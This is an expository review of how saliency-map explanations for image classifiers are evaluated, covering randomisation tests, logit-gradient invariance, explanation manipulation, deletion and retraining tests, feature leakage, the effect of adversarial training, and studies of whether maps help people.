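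*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that, in a large network, Guided Backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decisions. This explains why the method's maps are sharp and insensitive to the choice of class.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in several other methods, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods start with a relevance score at the output and pass it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. The shares for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and passing the scores back through several layers multiplies these matrices together.

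Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix is

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, giving scores of (1, 0). The scores are (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. A class that starts from (0, 1) reaches (0.496, 0.504) after three layers, so the two classes end up with almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, which decide the class, can then change little more than the overall scale of the map, and this scale is lost when the map is displayed.

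Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one photograph, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. Of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it failed too when they removed this interaction. The plain gradient keeps its negative values and doesn't converge in this way.

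### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise one of several objections to the randomisation tests: the results depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A trained network ought to rely on the digit, and a random network will also respond mainly to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. Similar maps may therefore be correct for both networks, in which case the similarity is no evidence for or against the method.

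They designed tasks on which the two networks should have different maps. In the first, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to identify the digit and another the shape. In the third, each image showed two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A ResNet reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

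On all these tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

Their experiments show that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. But training can change the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so a method that ignores only the last layers could still pass their version of the test. The objection also doesn't explain why the plain gradient changed so much more than Guided Backpropagation on the same images in the original tests.

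### Noise and partial randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for that difference in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that a second kind of test reversed the ranking. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

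This doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. A map that only outlines objects may also do well, because blurring an object's outline is likely to lower its score. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring makes the images partly unrealistic. They still consider the conflict a reason to look more closely at the randomisation test, and they found two faults in it.

One is in the measure of similarity. For a patch in maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares the average scores, and equals 1 when they match, by

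$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Let the averages match, both variances be 1 and $c$ be 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score 0.50. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero and score 0.005, which counts as an excellent result in the weight test. Noise contains no information about any model, but a method can lower its similarity score by adding it. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, so the measure favours them.

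The other fault is that randomising the top layers doesn't erase what the lower layers compute. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the patch should score low both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one unit's activation is ten times another's, and the next layer's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the stronger unit contributes positively, the weaker one contributes more only about 3% of the time.

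Randomising a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have connections that carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their old values. A faithful saliency map should then stay similar too, and a complete change in the map would overstate the change in the network.

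Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also report that Sundararajan and Taly got Integrated Gradients to pass by keeping the signs of its scores.

### Repairing the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these faults. The first version of their test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the network from the bottom up so that features learned by the lower layers don't survive. As expected, averaging made the gradient methods' maps more similar before and after randomisation, but it barely affected Guided Backpropagation.

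The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of that difference.

Their second version avoids comparing the two maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread over many bins. The test result is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network:

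$$\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

If a map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. An even split has an entropy of 0.69, so the result, which is the relative increase, is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive result from a faithful method because a random network has nothing definite to explain. A method that produces noise for the trained network gains little, since the entropy of its maps is already high. However, a map can become more complex for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, so this version replaces one assumption with another.

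Researchers still use the original test, and they sometimes conclude too much from it. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the weights of a new vision transformer produced maps with a low rank correlation with the originals, though the Pearson correlation was higher. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but random noise would also have had a low rank correlation with the original maps.

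If a model's predictions change but the saliency map stays the same, the method has a serious problem, at least on a task where the correct maps should differ. Passing this test is much weaker evidence in the method's favor, because it requires only that the map depend on the weights in some way.

### Different gradients with the same probabilities

The second condition is that a map must stay the same when the predictions do. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the gradient of a single logit violates this condition.

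Suppose a classifier has two features and two logits,

$$f_1=2x_1,\qquad f_2=x_2 .$$

The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), so the second feature seems irrelevant to the first class. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits makes them $2x_1+5x_2$ and $6x_2$, and changes the gradient of the first to (2, 5). The second feature now seems to be the stronger evidence for the first class.

The predictions have not changed, because the softmax divides $e^{f_1}$ by $e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}$, and adding the same amount to both logits multiplies the top and bottom by the same number. At the input (1, 1), the logits were 2 and 1 and are now 7 and 6, but the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 in both cases.

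Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $g$ to each logit's gradient. If $g$ can have any gradient, so can any one logit. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $g$.

The difference between the logits is $2x_1-x_2$ before and after the change, so its gradient is always (2, −1). This gradient correctly shows that increasing the second feature makes the first class less likely. Another option is the gradient of the class's log-probability, which is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so anything added to every logit cancels. At (1, 1) this gradient is (0.54, −0.27) for both versions of the classifier, which has the same direction as (2, −1).

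The plain gradient satisfies the axiom of implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, but only for the function that someone chooses to explain. The two classifiers compute the same probabilities from different logits, so the gradient of a logit describes a quantity that the network's predictions don't determine.

### What this means for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM differentiates a single logit with respect to the feature maps of an inner layer, so it has the same problem. Suppose a network ends by averaging two feature maps, $A^1$ for horses and $A^2$ for grass, to get $a_1$ and $a_2$. Let the logit for "horse" be $2a_1$ and the logit for "cow" be $a_2$. Apart from a constant factor, the Grad-CAM map for "horse" is $2A^1$, which highlights the horse. Adding $5a_2$ to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, but the map for "horse" becomes $2A^1+5A^2$. The grass may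 now be the brightest part of the map, even though grass is evidence for "cow" in this network.

Grad-CAM can still pass the randomisation tests because they check only the first condition. Randomising the last layer's weights changes the gradients of the logits, and therefore the map. The tests never compare two networks that make the same predictions, so a method that is sensitive to the weights may be responding to a property of them that doesn't affect the prediction.

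Applying Grad-CAM's formula to the difference between two logits fixes this. In the example, the result for "horse" against "cow" is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2A^1-A^2)$, with or without the added term. The user has to name the alternative class, but naming it often makes the question clearer.

The added function in the example is artificial, and ordinary training may not produce anything so misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look orderly when they could be almost anything. They point out that $e^{f_i(x)}$, suitably scaled, can be read as the joint probability density of input $x$ and class $i$. The gradient of the "horse" logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of horse images, which is different from making it more likely to be a horse than a cow.

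They suggest that gradients look orderly when this hidden model of the data resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained networks to strengthen or weaken the resemblance. Strengthening it made the gradients more structured and better as explanations, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Strengthening it also reduced one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%, so a clearer gradient map doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate classifier.

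The argument also affects tests that erase pixels and record the change in a logit. That change includes any change in $g$, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy as well.

### Altered maps

Other researchers have changed saliency maps without adding the same term to every logit. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work by Kindermans and colleagues (2017), who added a constant shift to the input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The output stayed the same, but the maps from some methods changed.

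For example, suppose a black pixel has the value 0 and a weight of 3. If we add 10 to the pixel and subtract 30 from the bias, the network gives the same output. The gradient is still 3, but Gradient × Input changes from 0 to 30. Integrated Gradients also changes from 0 to 30 if the baseline stays at 0, but doesn't change if the baseline moves to 10 with the pixel.

Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) left the network unchanged and found that small changes to an image could disrupt its map. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to make the map match a target of their choice. The altered images looked almost exactly like the originals. One map displayed a sentence disclosing the manipulation. Another, for a photograph of a dog, closely resembled the map for a photograph of a cat.

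They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 randomly selected images for each: the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related method PatternAttribution. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. They obtained similar results on three other networks and on a second set of images. Someone who controls the image could therefore mislead a doctor who relies on a map to check a diagnosis, even though the network's diagnosis stays the same.

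### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the gradient can change while the output stays the same. The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the input's level set, the surface of inputs with the same output. A small step along this surface hardly turns the gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it a lot where the surface is sharply curved.

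With two features, the surface is a curve. If the curve is a circle, a step of 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about 6 degrees when the radius is 1 and by 57 degrees when the radius is 0.1. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the gradient changes direction abruptly. In the two-unit network, the gradient changes from (2, 2) to (5, −4) at the point (1, 0.5), a turn of about 84 degrees.

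Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks that use a smooth replacement for the ReLU,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which rounds off the kink. A large $\beta$ gives almost a ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle bend. If $n(p)$ is the gradient at $p$ scaled to length 1, then for two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same output,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta C\,d(p,q),$$

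where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface in the area, $d(p,q)$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. Two images can be very close in a straight line and still be far apart along a winding surface, so the bound may allow a large change even between images that look identical.

Since a smaller $\beta$ gives a smaller bound, they propose keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing the map from a copy with softplus units. A $\beta$ of around 1 worked well. For all six methods, the smoothed maps of altered images again resembled the maps of the originals. The smoothed methods were also much harder to manipulate when the altered images were designed to account for the smoothing.

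In a one-layer network, this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and nearly Gaussian noise. In deeper networks, the two methods give maps that look similar and are about equally hard to manipulate. Smoothing the units takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes a pass for every noisy copy.

The smoothed map describes the softplus copy, which can differ from the network that makes the predictions. For the logit $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at $x=0.5$, the true gradient is 0, but the softplus version with $\beta=1$ has a gradient of 0.76. The positive gradient correctly indicates that the logit will rise if $x$ increases far enough, but it is wrong for any change that keeps $x$ below 1.

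## Whether a saliency map marks the features the model uses

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still highlight pixels that the network does not use. Checking this directly requires already knowing which pixels the network uses, so most tests remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the predictions change. A few use artificial images in which the researchers know where the relevant pixels are.

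### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that are now common. The deletion test removes an image's pixels from highest score to lowest and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

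Suppose a network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9, and we divide the photograph into four patches. If removing the patches one at a time in the order given by one map lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the area under the curve is 0.25. If the order given by another map lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.58, so the first map, with its smaller area, scores better on the test.

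The weakness of deletion tests is that masked images are unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. This unfamiliarity may also explain a steep deletion curve.

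The two tests also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that insertion starts from an arbitrary image, such as a black one, which is far from the photograph. Maps that spread their scores widely do well on insertion because the test soon adds secondary information from all over the picture. Deletion starts from the photograph and favours sharper maps. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early steps stay close to the input the map is supposed to explain.

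### How the mask can decide the result

The value that replaces removed pixels can affect the result of a deletion test as much as the saliency map does. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways. Three replaced each patch with a fixed intensity: black, white or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the methods, where lower is better.

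| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of the random ranking, so someone who ran only this version would conclude that all the maps were meaningless. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM maps clearly beat random. Poolpol and colleagues blame the black and white values, which lay outside the range of any test scan. They consider attention masking the soundest choice, although a transformer may not have learned to handle missing patches either.

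HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with all four masks, even though it was designed to be more faithful. Its guarantee covers only networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, so it does not apply to this transformer. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a faithful method should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one, but they leave open whether their ranking would hold for better models.

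*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a small convolutional network on photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, and the network identified the disease in 99.52% of test images. The study ran the deletion test on 200 images with Grad-CAM and with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately. The areas under the deletion curve were 0.356 and 0.340, compared with 0.225 for random deletion, so removing the maps' highest-ranked pixels did less damage than removing pixels at random.

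Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of each photograph and signs of disease are spread across it, so cutting out one compact region leaves most of the diseased tissue in view. They put more weight on the insertion test, in which the maps scored 0.932 and 0.925, compared with 0.902 for random.

Their explanation is plausible, but random deletion may also score low because the network is sensitive to speckle. The test replaced pixels with blurred ones, so random deletion produced a speckled mixture of sharp and blurred pixels over the whole leaf. In a separate experiment, the same network tolerated moderate blur well but lost much of its accuracy when the researchers added noise. The advantage in the insertion test is small, because even a random order restored the prediction almost at once.

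Two of the same researchers got the opposite result with a similar network for sign language. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), the area under the deletion curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random deletion. A signing hand takes up a small part of the picture, so removing one region can remove nearly all the evidence. A deletion score therefore depends on both how concentrated the evidence is and whether the map is faithful.

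### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They used each saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting. Because each network was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information.

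They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the features backwards, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the backward ranking seem reasonable. When they retrained the model, accuracy correctly held until all 12 were gone.

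The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation identified informative pixels no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient map, despite needing 15 times as many gradient computations.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. If a pixel's derivative alternates between 5 and −5 in the noisy copies, the plain average is 0, but the average square and the variance are both 25. The variants therefore pick out pixels that strongly affect the output in either direction.

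Retraining creates a new problem, because ROAR scores a map of one network by the accuracy of another. For the network that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark, so ROAR removes it from every photograph. The new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves and may be just as accurate, in which case the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is gone. They recommend looking for sudden drops in accuracy as the share of removed pixels rises.

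ROAR also appears to reward blurry maps. In a test on small colour images in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, which produces finer maps. Once blurred, the InputIBA maps did as well as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test.

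The poor results for input gradients may come partly from the speckled appearance of their maps. When a map's top pixels are scattered, a new network can recover most of what they contained from the pixels next to them, even after they are removed. The top pixels of a blurry map cover whole regions, so removing them leaves fewer neighbouring pixels to recover the information from.

### Comparing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels

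Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, set out to test one assumption behind gradient maps: that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. ROAR looks only at the highest-ranked pixels. Their test, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{PredPower}(\text{top }k)-\mathrm{PredPower}(\text{bottom }k).$$

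Here $\mathrm{PredPower}(\text{top }k)$ is the best accuracy a network of the same design can reach when each image keeps only the fraction $k$ of pixels with the largest derivatives and the rest are set to zero. The other term is the same accuracy when each image keeps the pixels with the smallest derivatives instead. Shah and colleagues estimated both accuracies by training new networks. If a network reaches 60% accuracy with the top 10% of pixels and 70% with the bottom 10%, DiffROAR is −10 percentage points and the assumption fails. Ranking the pixels at random gives an average DiffROAR of zero.

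They applied the test to ordinary networks and to adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training means searching for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then training the network on the altered image. The four datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
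|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10\%$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below $k=40\%$ | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below $k=40\%$ | Positive |

The negative values mean that new networks learned more from the pixels that the ordinary network's gradient ranked lowest. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with three other network designs. At $k=20\%$, the ordinarily trained networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while the adversarially trained networks scored about 15. Training against larger changes to the images raised the scores further.

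DiffROAR still trains new networks and assumes that they learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to do so, but concede that the test is not conclusive because of this assumption. They therefore built a dataset in which they knew the relevant pixels in advance.

### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square patch crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes and so carries no information about the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block. The design imitates photographs, where the object can appear in different places and the background also contains edges.

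Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network, each with both ordinary and adversarial training. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the whole patch left nearly every prediction unchanged, which confirmed that the networks relied on the digit. A map that marks the features the model uses should therefore highlight only the digit.

The gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the gradients of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The result was the same for other digits and for a version with all ten.

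Shah and colleagues suggested that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their digits, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they made BlockMNIST-Top, a version with the digit always in the upper block. The ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit in this version. The gradients should still have highlighted the patch if the networks were simply responding to its lines. The researchers also ruled out leftovers from the random starting weights as the cause, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

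Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all leaked on ordinary networks as well. Occlusion can leak even though it makes finite changes to the image, because covering part of the patch can move the logit a little without changing the predicted class.

The derivatives in the patch are correct, because the output would change if strokes of a digit began to appear there, but they don't show that the patch contributed to this prediction.

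### A theorem about leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each input has $d$ blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label $y$, which is 1 or −1. Every block contains a little noise, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise.

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many units. Earlier work had shown that if training converges in this limit, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, one whose lowest score for the right answer over all examples is as high as possible for weights of a given size. Shah and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small enough, there is such a classifier whose loss $\mathcal L$ satisfies, for every example,

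$$\big\|(\nabla_x \mathcal L)_j\big\| = c>0 \ \text{ for } j\le d/2, \qquad \big\|(\nabla_x \mathcal L)_j\big\| = 0 \ \text{ for } j>d/2 .$$

The gradient is zero in the blocks that never contain the pattern. It is equally large throughout the first half, so it doesn't show which block contains the pattern in this input.

With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, every input has a single 1 or −1 among its first five numbers and zeros elsewhere. The simplest solution is to add up the five numbers:

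$$f_A(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}x_i .$$

This function always gives the right answer, and its derivative is 1 for all five numbers, whichever one is filled. The following function gives the same output for every input in the dataset:

$$f_B(x)=2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-0.5)\big].$$

Its derivative is 2 for the filled number and 0 for the empty ones, so its gradient map marks only the filled number, as a user would want. A network can represent either function, and nothing in the data favours $f_B$.

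Adversarial training favours $f_B$. Suppose an adversary may change each number by up to 0.35. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), subtracting 0.35 from each of the five numbers lowers $f_A$ from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the answer. For $f_B$, the changes to the empty positions have no effect, and the change to the filled one lowers the output only to 0.3. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast in networks with 10,000 hidden units trained on this dataset. Ordinary training produced gradients that gave equal weight to all five positions, while adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 produced gradients that picked out the filled one.

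The theorem shows that a maximum-margin classifier with leaking gradients exists, but it doesn't show that every training run finds one, and real networks have finite width. The BlockMNIST experiments are better evidence that leakage happens in practice.

### Why adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and researchers call this part the data manifold. A small change along the manifold turns one realistic image into another, while a change away from it produces an unrealistic image.

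The earlier example of two features that are always equal in real data shows what this means for gradients. The function $x_1+50(x_1-x_2)$ has the gradient (51, −50), which we can split into two perpendicular parts:

$$(51,-50)=(0.5,\,0.5)+(50.5,\,-50.5).$$

The gradient is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which points along the line where all real inputs lie, and (50.5, −50.5), which is perpendicular to that line. The second component makes up 99.99% of the gradient's squared length, so it dominates the saliency map even though it has no effect on the model's output for real inputs.

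Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if little of its response to random noise comes from changes away from the manifold. They prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the fraction of the response due to these changes approaches the fraction of the gradient's squared length due to its off-manifold component. A model is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the manifold.

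Srinivas and colleagues then ask why training for robustness should have this effect, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction alike. If training adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, the model in the example can lower that penalty by dropping the part (50.5, −50.5) and becoming $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Its output on every real input stays the same, and so does the ordinary loss. Shrinking the part (0.5, 0.5) would change the output on real inputs and raise the loss, so training removes the useless part first. They offer this as an argument, not a proof, and rely on experiments to show that robust networks behave this way.

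They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with penalties of different strengths and measured how the output responded to changes along the manifold and away from it. They had to estimate the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Weaker penalties made the networks less sensitive only to changes away from the manifold. Stronger penalties also made them less sensitive to changes along it, and accuracy fell steeply.

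Srinivas and colleagues also compared the input gradients with the output of a diffusion model, a generative model that can show which changes would make an image more typical. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate strengths. This comparison measures how much a gradient looks like something from the real world, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Another experiment tests more directly what the model uses, by adding the letter "A" to handwritten digits as an irrelevant distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The paper notes that this kind of saliency map is useful only if part of the image is irrelevant to the class. If every region carries some information, even the gradient of an ideal classifier may highlight the whole image.

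### Whether the cleaner maps are truer of ordinary models

A gradient map from an adversarially trained network describes that network, and it may be wrong about an ordinary network trained on the same data. The functions $f_A$ and $f_B$ agree on every real input but respond differently to a change in an empty position. Trained networks usually differ even on real inputs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that adversarial training reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. The two CIFAR-10 networks must therefore have disagreed on at least 10.4% of the test images.

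A robust model's saliency map can't be used to explain an existing ordinary model. Someone who is free to choose the model can deploy the robust one instead. Its gradients better match the features it uses, but it makes more errors.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested how 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision respond to these maps. Each student saw gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one map per image from each of three networks: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra layer that blurs the feature maps. The students didn't know which network a map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification.

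| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Faithfulness on CIFAR-10 (ROAD) | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.20 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.23 | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.24 | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the blurred network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's map and 15% chose the ordinary network's. Participants described the ordinary network's maps as noisy.

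The ratings measure how convincing the maps are. Trust rose by about one point on a five-point scale, although the two robust networks were wrong about twice as often on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The gain in measured faithfulness was much smaller, and on Fashion-MNIST adversarial training alone slightly lowered it, from 0.22 to 0.21. Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made maps less stable by one measure, so they could change noticeably when the logits hardly changed. Blurring the feature maps reduced this problem. Participants didn't have to find a fault in a network, so the study can't show whether the preferred maps would have helped them do that.

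### Whether maps help people find faults

Grad-CAM helped its inventors find the bias in their classifier of doctors and nurses, but they knew the task well and could check their suspicion in the data. Controlled studies are less favourable. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced known faults into image classifiers. Some methods revealed that a classifier relied on the background, but they didn't reliably identify mislabelled training examples. In the paper's study with human participants, as Shah and colleagues summarise it, people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

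That result makes sense if the fault is already visible in the predictions. When a classifier labels a beagle a poodle, anyone can see the error without a map. Maps would be most valuable for a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the one that recognised horses by a watermark.

For *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on images with artificial clues to the label and confirmed that the models relied on them. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know in advance what to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes pointed to a clue that the model didn't use. Feature leakage produces such false alarms, since the gradient can highlight a region that played no part in the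 prediction.

Saliency maps don't necessarily improve people's judgements either. In a randomised trial by Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, people guessed the ages of faces in photographs with the help of a model. Seeing the model's prediction made their guesses more accurate, but adding a saliency map made no significant difference. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce people's trust in the model.

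*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested how well seven saliency methods located signs of disease that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than other radiologists given the same task. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from a method that starts with a coarse grid.

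This comparison is useful to anyone who hopes to find an abnormality by looking at the map. Like the earlier tests that used boxes drawn around objects, it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model may be using something other than the abnormality, such as a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray.

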